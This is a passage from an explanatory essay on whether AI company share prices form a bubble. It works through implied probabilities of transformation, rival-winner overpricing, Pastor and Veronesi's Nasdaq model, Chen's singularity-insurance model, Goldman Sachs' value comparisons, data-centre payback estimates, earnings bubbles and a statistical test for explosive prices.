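The weights can change the implied probability even more. If transformation makes investors three times as rich and γ is 2, they value an extra dollar in that future only one ninth as much, and the implied probability rises from 2% to 20%. If transformation instead leaves them a quarter poorer and γ is 4, they value the extra dollar about 3.2 times as much, and the implied probability falls to 0.6%. Inferring a 2% chance from the price therefore assumes that investors would value an extra dollar equally in both futures.

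### Small probabilities of infinity

Furman made a short version of this argument in the November conversation that Krugman published. After explaining why AI might be a bubble, he said that "small probabilities of infinity" gave him pause, because Anthropic would not need a very high chance of taking over everything in the world to justify its valuation. Furman keeps practically all his financial assets in a global stock fund, and said that in this sense he was implicitly betting against a bubble, though he would not be at all surprised if there was one.

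If the payoff were literally infinite, the calculation would be useless. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so Anthropic's shares would be an equally good bargain at $83 or $83 million. Durand's growth-stock paradox has the same flaw. Part of the remedy in both cases is to cap the payoff, because no company can earn more than the world produces.

That limit is very high. If γ is 1 and impatience is 1% a year, all future world output is worth about $12,400 trillion today. A company with a one-in-12,400 chance of receiving all of it would be worth an extra $1 trillion. Furman's argument therefore still holds when infinity is replaced with the largest possible finite number. The assumption that shareholders would collect is less plausible. A company that took over everything would have no customers with money to spend, and it would be powerful enough to ignore the claims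 of people who bought its shares in 2026.

Less extreme payoffs require higher probabilities. According to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026), Anthropic has told investors that its market is worth $30 trillion a year, about a quarter of world GDP. Like SpaceX's figure, this is the revenue the company would have if it won every possible customer. Suppose it did so in ten years, with Damodaran's operating margin of 27.5% and a tax rate of 25%. It would then make $6.2 trillion a year after tax. If those profits then grew 3% a year, they would be worth about $34 trillion today at a 10% discount rate, and the implied probability would be 3%. If Anthropic won only a third of the market, the implied probability would be 9%.

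### Rivals who cannot all win

In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, an interview about valuing SpaceX, Damodaran called the $26 trillion AI market in the company's prospectus the largest he had ever seen. He thought even a less optimistic estimate would imply a very big business, but noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also pursuing the same market.

Cornell and Damodaran (2020), in *The Big Market Delusion*, describe how this can lead to overpricing. A big market attracts founders and investors who are overconfident about their own company's chances. Each company's price may look defensible, but the prices together exceed what the market can support, and a correction follows. Suppose five companies compete for a prize worth $10 trillion, and the buyers of each company's shares give it a 30% chance of winning. Each company then costs $3 trillion. Together they cost $15 trillion,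 although at most one will win the $10 trillion. The paper's three cases are online shops in the 1990s, online advertising and cannabis.

The investor Rob Arnott applies the idea to AI in Morningstar's *AI May Be Another 'Big Market Delusion'*. He accepts that AI could transform work, but he disputes the belief that all of today's leading companies will succeed, because he thinks new companies or existing competitors are likely to displace them.

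The objection weakens as the prize grows. Suppose three rivals cost $1.5 trillion each, no more than one can win, and a loser is worth $0.5 trillion. If the winner will be worth $3 trillion, each company needs a 40% chance of winning to justify its price, and the three chances add up to an impossible 120%. If the winner will be worth $5 trillion, the required chances add up to 67%, and if it will be worth $50 trillion, they add up to only 6%. So an investor who believes in a $50 trillion prize can buy all three without contradicting themselves.

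### Why an implied probability is not evidence

Every price below the largest possible payoff implies some probability of transformation, so that probability supports the price only if it is believable. In the $50 trillion example, a price of $15 trillion would require a 29% chance of transformation, which many people would reject. But doubling the price from $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion only raises the required chance from 2% to 5%, and nobody has a record of past AI transformations that would help them choose between those two estimates. The argument therefore cannot be used to distinguish a fair price from one twice as high, which means it cannot be used to detect a bubble.

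A 2% chance that a particular company will be worth $50 trillion is a strong claim that needs evidence, just as a 50% chance would. Defenders of a high price sometimes treat such an estimate as cautious because the probability is low. Sceptics are also mistaken when they call a price too high merely because the company will probably disappoint its investors.

### Uncertainty about growth

Testing such an argument requires a measure other than the price that depends on the same uncertainty. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, Pastor and Veronesi (2004; journal version 2006) suggested the volatility of share prices. The Nasdaq Composite rose from 1,114 in August 1996 to a peak close of 5,049 on 10 March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. Pastor and Veronesi concluded that this was "not necessarily" a bubble.

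They were replying to Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, who had argued that internet companies would have to grow implausibly fast to justify their prices. Their reply uses the effect seen earlier with terminal values, where uncertainty about growth raises the average of the multiple 1/(r − g). Suppose investors require a return of 20% a year, and a share costs 50 times its dividend. If investors know the growth rate, it must be 18% to justify that price. But if every rate within about seven percentage points of the average is equally likely, an average of 13.06% is enough.

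Average growth of 13% is easier to believe than certain growth of 18%, but the example is very sensitive to the assumed range of growth rates. The range runs from 6.1% to 19.99%, just below the discount rate, and its fastest tenth provides about two thirds of the share's value. Raising the whole range by 0.02 percentage points would make the value infinite.

Pastor and Veronesi's main model avoids this problem and can handle companies that pay no dividends. It compares a company's market capitalisation with its book value, which is roughly what the accounts say the shareholders' stake is worth. The company may earn a higher return on book value than ordinary companies do, but nobody knows how much higher. This advantage fades very slowly until a strong competitor arrives, which ends it and leaves the company worth only its book value. For the Nasdaq as a whole, the chance of this is about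 one in twenty each year.

At the peak, Nasdaq companies were worth 8.55 times their book value. The calculations here assume that investors required an extra 3% a year to hold shares in general instead of safe bonds. If investors had known that Nasdaq companies would earn three percentage points a year more than companies on the older exchanges, the model gives a ratio of only 4.87. If they were unsure about that advantage, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the ratio rises to 7.41. A standard deviation of 3.38 points gives the actual 8.55.

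More uncertainty also makes prices more volatile, since each piece of news shifts investors' expectations more. The model predicts that the Nasdaq's yearly volatility would be 47% with a standard deviation of 3.38, but only 25% without uncertainty. Actual volatility was 41% in March 2000 and averaged 47% over that year. Across 2,691 Nasdaq companies, those whose prices took more uncertainty to justify also tended to have more volatile shares, with a correlation of 53%.

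For individual companies, the model can convert a price into the kind of probability Furman had in mind. Pastor and Veronesi calculated that Yahoo's price, 78 times its book value, was consistent with a one in 152 chance of it becoming "the next Microsoft". By this they meant that Yahoo would earn a higher average return on book value over the following 12 years than Microsoft had over the previous 12. They did not consider that probability implausibly high. Amazon and Priceline were harder to justify, because in 1999 each had lost more than its entire book value. Even with uncertainty, investors had to expect them to earn about ten percentage points a year more than ordinary companies.

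The model can also explain much of the crash. The Nasdaq companies' return on book value fell from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000. Investors who started with the beliefs above should then have cut the expected advantage from 3 percentage points to 0.9, and the ratio of price to book value should have fallen from 6.9 at the end of 1999 to 3.4 a year later, close to the actual ratio of 3.5.

### Objections to the Nasdaq calculation

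Matching both the price and the volatility is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because nobody can observe several of the model's inputs. The expected advantage that fits is 2 points if the extra return on shares is 2%, and 4 points if it is 4%. If competition arrives after 15 years on average instead of 20, the advantage has to be about 5 points. A bubble would probably also make prices volatile, so volatility is not evidence for one explanation over the other. Pastor and Veronesi accept that some investors behaved irrationally, and claim only that irrationality is not needed to explain the level of prices.

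The timing also fits poorly. When they hold the expected advantage at 2 points, the uncertainty they calculate rises from about 3% at the end of 1999 to about 4% at the end of 2001, when prices had already collapsed. This may only show that the expected advantage did not stay at 2 points. But investors in their model can only become more certain as they learn, so the model cannot explain how uncertainty grew.

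*Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Xiong, 2013) gives two examples of prices that no amount of uncertainty can justify. In one, 3Com sold 5% of Palm, its handheld computer subsidiary, in early 2000 and kept the other 95%. At the market price, 3Com's remaining Palm shares were worth $23 billion more than the whole of 3Com. Even the prospect of a spectacular future for Palm could not justify this gap, because buying 3Com was a cheaper way to own a stake in Palm. Short sellers could not correct the prices quickly because so few Palm shares were available to borrow.

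The other example comes from China, where 18 companies issued put warrants between 2005 and 2008. A put warrant gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price. If that price is 5 yuan, the warrant can never pay more than 5 yuan, even if the share price falls to zero. Chinese share prices had risen so far that most of the warrants were almost certain to expire worthless. Yet investors traded them frantically, and at one point a warrant on WuLiang shares cost more than its maximum possible payout.

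These cases show that bubbles can exist and that investors overpaid for at least some technology shares in 2000, but not that the Nasdaq as a whole was overpriced. The same test is hard to apply to AI companies, because the most Anthropic could ever pay its owners is far above any price investors have offered.

Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies the theory to AI, using this paper and two others by Pastor and Veronesi, including their 2009 model of technological revolutions. It concludes that the prices of AI shares will fall relative to profits and book value as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. The models do not predict when the boom will end, or whether it will end badly. The conclusion describes the typical outcome, not the average one. In the example with a 2% chance of transformation, the company's value falls from $1.5 trillion to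 $0.5 trillion in 49 cases out of 50 when investors learn the truth, and rises to $50 trillion in the other case.

### AI shares as insurance

Most of the examples so far have treated a dollar as equally valuable in every future. But AI shares might be worth more than their average payoff if they pay most when their owners need money most. A translator who fears that AI will take her work could buy Nvidia shares for the same reason she insures her house. Home insurance is a sensible purchase even though it pays out less than it costs on average.

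The idea builds on *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, published in 2012 as *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns*. Innovation reduces the profits of existing companies and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Much of the gain goes to people who will found companies later. Investors cannot buy shares in those companies yet, so they cannot fully protect themselves against this displacement risk. Shares in fast-growing companies offer partial protection, which helps explain why investors accept lower average returns on them.

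*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies this to transformative AI. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper. He gave them an outline and 25 tests, and they revised a draft repeatedly until most of the tests passed. He picked the most promising of several early drafts and corrected a few errors by hand at the end. His preface lists the remaining problems. The agents missed relevant research, including Korinek and Suh's growth model, and set consumption after human extinction to zero when it should be undefined. One of the paper's results, about when investors would want to block AI development, is false as written, partly because of a flaw in Chen's outline. These errors do not affect the prices below, which follow from the paper's equations.

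In the model, a typical household buys public shares and so determines their prices. A separate group of AI owners holds private AI companies, which the household cannot buy. Total consumption normally grows by 2% a year, but each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Total consumption then jumps by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before. AI companies' part of all public dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' become only 1.2 times as large. Further singularities can follow. Some singularities cause human extinction, after which no share pays anything.

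The household is fairly cautious, with a γ of 4. After losing a quarter of its consumption, it values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much as before, so it gives a high weight to the future in which AI shares pay best. The table shows the share price as a multiple of the yearly dividend, with no extinction risk and with a 20% chance that a singularity causes extinction.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction risk | Other shares, no extinction risk | AI shares, 20% extinction risk | Other shares, 20% extinction risk |
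|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 17.4 | 11.4 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends, while other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. Most of this gap comes from the insurance that AI shares provide. If the household valued a dollar after a singularity no more than it otherwise would, the ratios would be 11.8 and 9.7. Extinction risk narrows the gap because the household can't collect the insurance if it is dead.

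The paper also contains a simpler formula, which gives about 76 for AI shares instead of 26.5. The formula assumes that each singularity would increase AI dividends as much as the first. But AI companies' part of all dividends more than doubles in the first singularity, from 15% to 32%, and rises only to about 46% in the second. Chen's table accounts for this smaller increase, so its figures are more reliable.

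The household accepts lower average returns on AI shares in exchange for the insurance they provide. With the 1% chance, AI shares return about 5.9% in a year without a singularity, compared with 9.7% for other shares. In a year with a singularity, they return about 150%, compared with 32%. On average, AI shares return 7.3% and other shares return 9.9%. The price of AI shares has no bubble component, because it equals the present value of their dividends to the household that buys them. Someone whose income did not depend on AI would do better, on average, with other shares, and might well call AI shares overpriced.

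### Doubts about the insurance premium

The argument depends on who determines share prices. Chen's household loses income when AI advances, but much of the stock market belongs to wealthy people, many of whom live mainly on their investments. If the household kept its full share of the 50% gain, it would value extra money less after a singularity, and AI shares would cost only about 9 times their dividends, hardly more than other shares.

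The model also fits current interest rates badly. With a γ of 4 and growth of 2%, it predicts a safe real interest rate of nearly 13% if there is no chance of a singularity, and above 10% if the chance is 1% a year. The yield on ten-year inflation-linked US bonds was about 2.9% in early December 2026. These numbers affect the size of the premium but not the general idea.

The paper's direct evidence is thin. The Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which is consistent with a premium on AI shares. But as the paper acknowledges, some of that difference reflects faster profit growth, and both indexes mix AI companies with others.

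### When no price is high enough

In a more severe version of Chen's model, a singularity raises total consumption tenfold but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of what it was, so the household consumes half as much as before. The yearly chance of a singularity is 0.5%, and 5% of singularities cause extinction. With these numbers, the model gives no finite price for AI shares.

The paper explains this by saying that the household would value extra money 160,000 times as much. That figure reflects the household's smaller share of the total but leaves out the total's tenfold growth, which offsets most of the loss. When consumption halves and γ is 4, an extra dollar becomes 16 times as valuable.

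Sixteen is still enough to make the price infinite. In a singularity, AI dividends would become about 21 times as large. If an AI share pays $1 this year, next year's dividend is worth $2.37 today, because a small chance of a huge payment at a time of great need outweighs the discount for waiting. Later dividends are worth even more, so their total value grows without limit. The price of other shares is also infinite, since their next dividend is worth $1.45 for each $1 they pay now, so the result gives no reason to prefer AI shares.

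The infinite price also depends on the assumption that singularities can keep happening, each multiplying output by ten. If only one could ever happen, prices would be very high but finite, at about 163 times dividends for AI shares and about 67 times for other shares. No real market could have an infinite price, because households have limited money to spend. The result is better read as a sign that the assumptions are too extreme.

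Government payments to households can also lower the price of AI shares. Suppose that after a singularity, the government takes 30% of what the AI owners consume and wastes more than a quarter of it before paying the rest to the household. The household still ends up 3.5 times as rich as before, because there is ten times as much to share out. It has little need for AI shares as insurance, so they cost only about 9 times their dividends. A believable promise to share the gains could therefore lower AI share prices even if the government took nothing from the companies.

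### What happens when private AI companies list

The premium in Chen's model exists because households cannot buy the private companies that gain most from AI. This suggests that the premium should shrink as those companies list their shares, although the paper does not test this. SpaceX listed in June 2026. In November, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list, ABC News reported. Households worried about AI can now buy Anthropic's shares, so they have less reason to pay extra for Nvidia's.

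The change so far is small. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in its IPO, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That is about 6% of the company using the larger share count, and OpenAI is still private.

Chen's account and the disagreement models both predict that AI shares will fall as more of this equity comes onto the market, so a fall would not prove Chen right. In the disagreement models, prices fall because the most optimistic investors can only buy so much. Some of the insurance premium might remain even after all existing AI companies are listed, because most workers cannot sell their future wages to buy AI shares, and companies that have not yet been founded cannot be listed.

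## Comparing market prices with estimates of AI's total value

An investor can justify the price of any one AI company by assuming it will beat its rivals, but that argument can't justify all their prices together. Their combined profits must come either from the extra income AI creates or from somebody else's income. Economists can roughly estimate how much income will be available for those profits and compare it with the rise in the stock market's value.

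### Nine trillion dollars against twenty-seven

Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang of Goldman Sachs made the best-known comparison in July 2026. They estimated that the extra income AI could bring to the owners of US companies had a present value of about $9 trillion. AI-related companies had gained roughly $27 trillion in market value since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The gain had been $19 trillion seven months earlier, according to Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026).

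The method dates from autumn 2025, when Goldman Sachs cited estimates that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years, leaving GDP and company earnings roughly 15% higher (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*). The baseline present value was then $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion depending on productivity gains and the speed of adoption (investingLive, 2025). Market prices had already reached the top of that range. By July 2026 the baseline had risen by an eighth and the market gain by about 40%.

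A rough reconstruction, using illustrative inputs rather than Goldman's own, helps show what the $9 trillion depends on. Suppose US companies now earn $3.7 trillion a year after tax, about 12% of GDP, and those profits would grow by 3% a year without AI. AI raises profits above that baseline by 1.5% in the first year, 3% in the second, and so on up to 15% in the tenth year and every year after. If investors require a return of 8% a year, the extra profits are worth about $9 trillion today. The table changes one input at a time.

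| Input | Baseline | Needed to reach $27 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output after ten years | 15% | 45% |
| Part of the extra output that becomes profit | 12% | 36% |
| Discount rate | 8% | 4.9% |
| Time until the full gain arrives | Ten years | Impossible, as an immediate gain gives only $11 trillion |

Faster adoption does the least to close the gap between market prices and estimates of AI's total value. A lower discount rate could close the gap on its own only if shareholders accepted a return below the 5% they could get from a government bond. A 45% rise in output would require nearly four percentage points of extra growth a year, close to the average in RAND's simulations of AI that can replace workers completely.

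The profit share is the easiest input to defend. If 36% of the extra output became profit, profits would rise only from about 12% of GDP to 15%. Wilson and Chang likewise think that in the most credible optimistic scenarios, AI companies earn an unusually large share of total profits, but they doubt that share would last because competition tends to erode it.

Smaller changes to several assumptions can also have a large combined effect. With a 22.5% rise in output, 18% of it going to profit, and a discount rate of 7%, the reconstruction gives about $26 trillion. Moderate optimism about all three assumptions can therefore justify nearly the whole market gain. Goldman's comparison cannot rule out that combination, but it does show that optimism about just one assumption is not enough.

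### What the two totals include

Some of the $27 trillion gain has nothing to do with AI. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, also sell advertising, office software and groceries, and those businesses have grown since 2022. Goldman Sachs mentions this but doesn't estimate how much of the gain it explains. However, Lichtenberg reported that in 2025, even without the hyperscalers, the gains of chip companies and private AI developers already exceeded the $8 trillion baseline. Those gains are easier to attribute to AI alone.

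Shares also rise in ordinary times, because investors require a return. At 8% a year, companies worth $10 trillion in November 2022 would have been worth more than $13 trillion by July 2026 if they paid no dividends. A fair comparison would subtract this ordinary growth, about $3 trillion for every $10 trillion of starting value, from the rise in the companies' market value.

The $9 trillion also leaves out productivity gains outside the United States, in countries that produce about three quarters of world output. If AI raises productivity there too, American companies will collect some of the profit, because companies like Nvidia and Microsoft sell all over the world. However, the $9 trillion covers all US companies, including banks that use AI to cut costs, so the AI companies' share must be smaller.

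AI companies can also gain at the expense of other companies' shareholders. Suppose an AI developer earns $100 billion a year in profit from a product that replaces older software, and the makers of that software lose $70 billion a year in profit. The developer's shares rise to reflect the full $100 billion, but shareholders as a whole are only $30 billion a year better off. Adding up AI companies' expected profits therefore overstates AI's value to the stock market unless other companies' losses are subtracted.

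This could reconcile the two totals without any mispricing, but only if AI had made other companies worth $18 trillion less than they would otherwise have been. The companies that lose value may include AI companies. In October 2026, Google lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day after reporting disappointing growth in search advertising. According to *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026), its AI search features were drawing users away from the older advertisements and earning little in return. Goldman also warns of a "fallacy of aggregation", which closely resembles Cornell and Damodaran's big market delusion.

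### How much revenue the data centres need

Another approach is to start from what companies are spending, instead of from share prices, and estimate how much revenue the new equipment must bring in before it wears out.

Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet were together on course to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, according to *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, and buildings and power supply make up the rest. If all $800 billion went on AI, about $533 billion would go on equipment and $267 billion on buildings and power.

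Suppose the equipment lasts six years, the buildings last twenty, and investors require 10% a year. Equal yearly payments of $122 billion would cover the equipment, and another $31 billion a year would cover the buildings. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue, the owners need about $256 billion a year in revenue from what they bought in 2026 alone. After six years of spending at the same rate, they would need $1.5 trillion a year. Users would have to pay more than that, because the AI developers who rent the computers have other costs to cover.

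For comparison, Damodaran put the yearly revenue of all AI products and services at about $250 billion in November 2026. The required revenue depends heavily on how long chips stay useful. If the equipment lasted only three years, the 2026 purchases would need to bring in about $410 billion a year instead of $256 billion.

Professional estimates of the revenue needed vary, mostly because they cover different amounts of spending. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia calculates that about $750 billion of spending in 2026 requires $1.5 trillion of revenue from final customers over the life of the equipment, interest.co.nz reports. The example above gives a similar total, with $256 billion a year for six years. The consulting firm Bain estimates that the industry will need $2 trillion of new revenue a year by 2030.

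*After the AI Crash* (2026) cites a much lower figure from J.P. Morgan of $650 billion a year to justify $5 trillion of investment. That seems too low, because even with no running costs it would take almost eight years to pay back the investment, and many of the chips would be obsolete by then.

### The gap that Bernstein and Cummings found

*AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) applied the payback method to six companies, the five above and SpaceX. It estimated that they had spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion of revenue from it. The companies would need $2.4 trillion of AI revenue over the next six years to break even after paying for their capital, and $3.8 trillion to earn as much on AI as on their existing businesses.

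Those sums cover only money already spent. The companies are expected to spend another $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which would raise the requirement to between $13.1 trillion and $18.7 trillion over ten years. Just to break even, the six companies would need about as much revenue from AI in the next ten years as all their businesses earned in the last ten. Bernstein and Cummings also give a target that investors can check soon. The companies need AI revenue of $520 billion to $850 billion in the next year, roughly three to four and a half times as much as in the past year.

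Bernstein told Krugman that a Brookings paper had added to his worries. He did not name it, but he most likely meant Van Nieuwerburgh's, which estimates that the American AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. Under the assumptions in the example above, that would require revenue of about $2.5 trillion a year. This is within the range of estimates compared in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026), $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year by 2030.

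The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because estimates based on similar spending forecasts and chip lifetimes will be similar. Bernstein and Cummings describe the required revenue as five to six times the current level, which implies current revenue of about $500 billion, twice Damodaran's estimate. If his estimate is right, revenue would have to grow ten- to twelvefold in about four years.

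Most of the planned spending has not happened yet. If revenue disappoints, a hyperscaler such as Microsoft can cancel next year's chip orders, which reduces the revenue it needs to recover its investment. Payback calculations are therefore a weaker argument against hyperscalers' valuations than against those of their suppliers, because the cancelled orders would have been sales for companies such as Nvidia.

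Goldman economist Joseph Briggs and colleagues were more optimistic in October 2025, arguing that $8 trillion of extra income would easily cover the planned investment, Fortune (2025) reported. But the plans have grown since. Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion of data-centre spending has a present value of about $7.4 trillion if it is spread evenly over eight years and discounted at 8%. If the $9 trillion figure from July 2026 has to cover that spending, less than $2 trillion is left to justify higher share prices. Foreign customers and continued use after 2032 would add to that amount, but they would have to add a great deal to justify the rise in prices.

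### Earnings bubbles

The most common measure of whether shares are expensive is the price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by yearly profit per share. It gave little warning in 2026, because US share prices rallied but expected profits also rose quickly. As of July, the ratio of share prices to expected earnings had not risen that year. Wilson and Chang concluded that a pure "valuation bubble" was less likely than in the late 1990s, but that the risk of an "earnings bubble" might be growing.

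In an earnings bubble, investors pay a normal multiple of temporarily high profits. Suppose a chip maker earns $10 a share and trades at $250, or 25 times earnings. Of that profit, $6 comes from customers who are rushing to build data centres and will stop in three years, while the other $4 will last. At 25 times earnings, the lasting profit is worth $100, and three more years of the temporary profit are worth about $15 at a discount rate of 10%. The share is therefore worth about $115, less than half its price, but the price-earnings ratio looks ordinary because the temporary profit has raised both the price and the earnings.

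Earnings forecasts do not help much, because analysts usually look only a year or two ahead and the boom may last longer than that. Goldman Sachs warns that investors may be overestimating how long profits from the boom will continue beyond the next two or three years, especially at companies that supply the AI buildout.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks the suppliers' profits depend on investors' patience. He told Fortune (2026) that the suppliers' margins are real but come "out of capital raised by the layer losing money" rather than from final customers' spending. His description fits the hyperscalers less well in 2025, when they paid for most of their chips from their own profits on advertising and cloud services. By 2026, however, the combined investment of Van Nieuwerburgh's five companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow for the first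 time, and they were relying more on leases, joint ventures and private loans.

Accounting choices can add to reported profits too. A company that buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last three years records a cost of $20 billion a year. If it decides they will last six, the annual cost falls to $10 billion and its reported pre-tax profit rises by $10 billion, although it has paid the same cash. Google and Microsoft both lengthened the assumed life of their servers from three years in 2020 to six in 2025, and Meta went from three to five and a half, according to *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026), by the investor Jeremy Grantham and the financial historian Edward Chancellor for the investment firm GMO. If the chips become obsolete sooner than assumed, the companies will later have to record the costs they put off.

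One way to reduce the problem is to divide the price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the last ten years. Investors call this the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE. If the chip maker earned $4 a share for eight years and then $10 for two, its average is $5.20 and its CAPE is 48, nearly double the ordinary ratio. The CAPE for the whole US market was 40 in January 2026, compared with an average of 17.6 since 1880 and a peak of 43.5 in early 2000. The market's total value relative to GDP was the highest on record.

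If the $10 profit is permanent, however, the ordinary ratio is right and CAPE makes a fairly priced share look expensive. So the choice between the ratios depends on how long the profits will last, which is what investors already disagreed about.

### Who called it a bubble, and why

Bernstein calls AI "probably a bubble" and told Krugman that he keeps SpaceX out of his own portfolio. He also thinks AI is likely to raise productivity significantly and might be transformational. Cummings expects trillions of dollars of profit eventually, but not soon enough to justify the investments. Of the four quantities in the valuation formula, they mainly dispute the timing of the gains, Gₜ, but also the capture share, s, of the AI developers, which own little of their infrastructure and face cheap open-weight rivals.

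A delay in demand matters most for equipment that wears out. If customers arrive twenty years late, a railway may still have its tracks, but a chip will be scrap. A delay would also lower share prices, since at a discount rate of 10%, receiving a profit ten years later removes about 61% of its present value.

Gary Gensler, an economist at MIT and former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, was blunter. "It's already a bubble," he told CNN in November 2026, as quoted by Landymore. He argued that heavy investment in a new technology has always reached a plateau and then retreated. This is again a claim about the timing of Gₜ, but it does not quite establish that there is a bubble. Investors may already expect a plateau and retreat, and shares are overpriced only if the plateau comes sooner or the retreat is deeper than investors have priced in.

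GMO's verdict relies least on forecasts about AI. Grantham defines a bubble as an inflation-adjusted price more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend. He reports that in large developed stock markets, prices that high had always fallen back to the trend until the American peak of December 2021, after which they have not yet done so. His test uses none of the four quantities, but it depends on the old trend still applying, which believers in transformative AI deny.

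Chancellor expects s in the formula to be low, because AI may become a commodity like broadband and because each hyperscaler, fearing it will fall behind, invests more than makes sense for the group. He also wrote that AI's revenue for the year was below $50 billion, compared with a trillion dollars or more of investment. That evidence was soon outdated, since Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

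### The case that prices are fair

Nir Kaissar, a columnist at Bloomberg, argued in 2025 that the comparison with the dot-com years fails because today's leading companies are so profitable. The seven largest technology companies had earned a 68% return on shareholders' equity the previous year, more than double the figure for the top eight companies at the height of the dot-com boom. Bernstein and Cummings replied that nearly all of these companies' profit growth, apart from Nvidia's, came from businesses other than AI. That is a fair objection when judging AI investment, but someone who buys Microsoft shares also buys its other businesses, so their profits still help to justify the share price.

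Furman's global stock fund is only a mild bet against a bubble. If profits move from Google to Anthropic, or from an old software company to a new one, he loses on one holding and gains on another. He therefore doesn't need to know which company will win, but he does need total profits to be high enough to justify total prices. His doubts about customers' loyalty concern s, and his "small probabilities of infinity" concern p.

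*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives the most developed argument that prices could be consistent with what investors expect. It models an economy in which AI can bring sudden, large increases. Wachter and Wachter set the chance of such an increase at 50% in each of two years, which makes at least one increase 75% likely, and choose the long-run probability to fit the value of the stock market. Across their scenarios, AI adds 5 to 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030 and accounts for 8% to 39% of the economy.

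Wachter and Wachter therefore disagree with the sceptics mostly about p and Gₜ. Unusually, they also allow r to change. In their model, safe interest rates rise by only about half a percentage point, because the future becomes so risky, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. Investors thus discount future profits more heavily, and faster growth has to make up for the heavier discounting.

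The model takes the market's value as an input, so matching that value is not evidence that prices are right. The model is more useful for working backward from the value of the whole market to the growth investors would have to expect. That growth is about 7% a year on average over the long run, with a great deal of risk around it. This is well short of explosive growth but well above the 4% to 5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable for the next 10 to 15 years.

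## What price patterns and earlier technology booms can show

Wachter and Wachter, like nearly everyone else in this debate, needed a model of future profits to judge prices. Some researchers try to avoid that step by looking for the patterns a bubble would leave in prices, or by studying how investors fared in earlier booms.

### How a test for explosive prices works

The asset in the earlier example paid $5 a year, had a fundamental value of $100, and carried a $20 bubble component that grew by a sixth each year until it burst. Its price rose by $3.33 in the first year and by more each year after that, because each rise was one sixth of the amount by which the price already exceeded $100. Ordinary share prices are usually closer to a random walk, in which the next change does not depend on the current level.

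Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, look for such dependence with a regression:

Δyₜ = α + β yₜ₋₁ + ψ₁ Δyₜ₋₁ + … + εₜ

In this equation, y is the price divided by the dividend, Δy is its monthly change, and ε is the part of that change the equation doesn't explain. The ψ terms allow for short-run momentum. In a random walk, β is zero. If β is positive, the ratio rises faster the higher it is, which economists call explosive growth. For the asset above, with yearly data, β would be one sixth. Dividing by the dividend keeps ordinary growth from triggering the test, because a company whose price and dividend both grow by 5% a year has a constant ratio.

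The test statistic is the estimate of β divided by its standard error, so a high value means chance is an unlikely explanation. A single regression on a long history would miss most bubbles, because a three-year boom is a small part of a 140-year record and the crash that follows makes the ratio look as if it always returns to normal. Phillips and colleagues therefore run the regression on every stretch of at least 36 months and keep the largest statistic. Their S&P 500 data cover 1,680 months, from 1871 to 2010, which gives about 1.35 million overlapping stretches.

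The largest of a million statistics will be high even if nothing unusual happened. To find out how high, Phillips and colleagues simulated 2,000 random walks of the same length and put each through the same procedure. Only 5% of them produced a maximum above 2.80, and 1% above 3.31. The maximum in the real data was 4.21, from the window between April 1976 and June 1999.

To date an episode, the procedure runs the test for each month on every possible window ending that month. The episode begins when the largest of the resulting statistics first exceeds its critical value, and ends when it falls back below. A minimum length excludes blips. Since the calculation for each month uses no later prices, a central bank could run it in real time.

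The method identifies November 1928 to September 1929, March 1986 to September 1987, and July 1995 to August 2001, all periods that many people would call bubbles. It also identifies October 2008 to April 2009, when share prices were collapsing, because a positive β shows that a price movement is self-reinforcing, whether up or down.

### Results for AI shares

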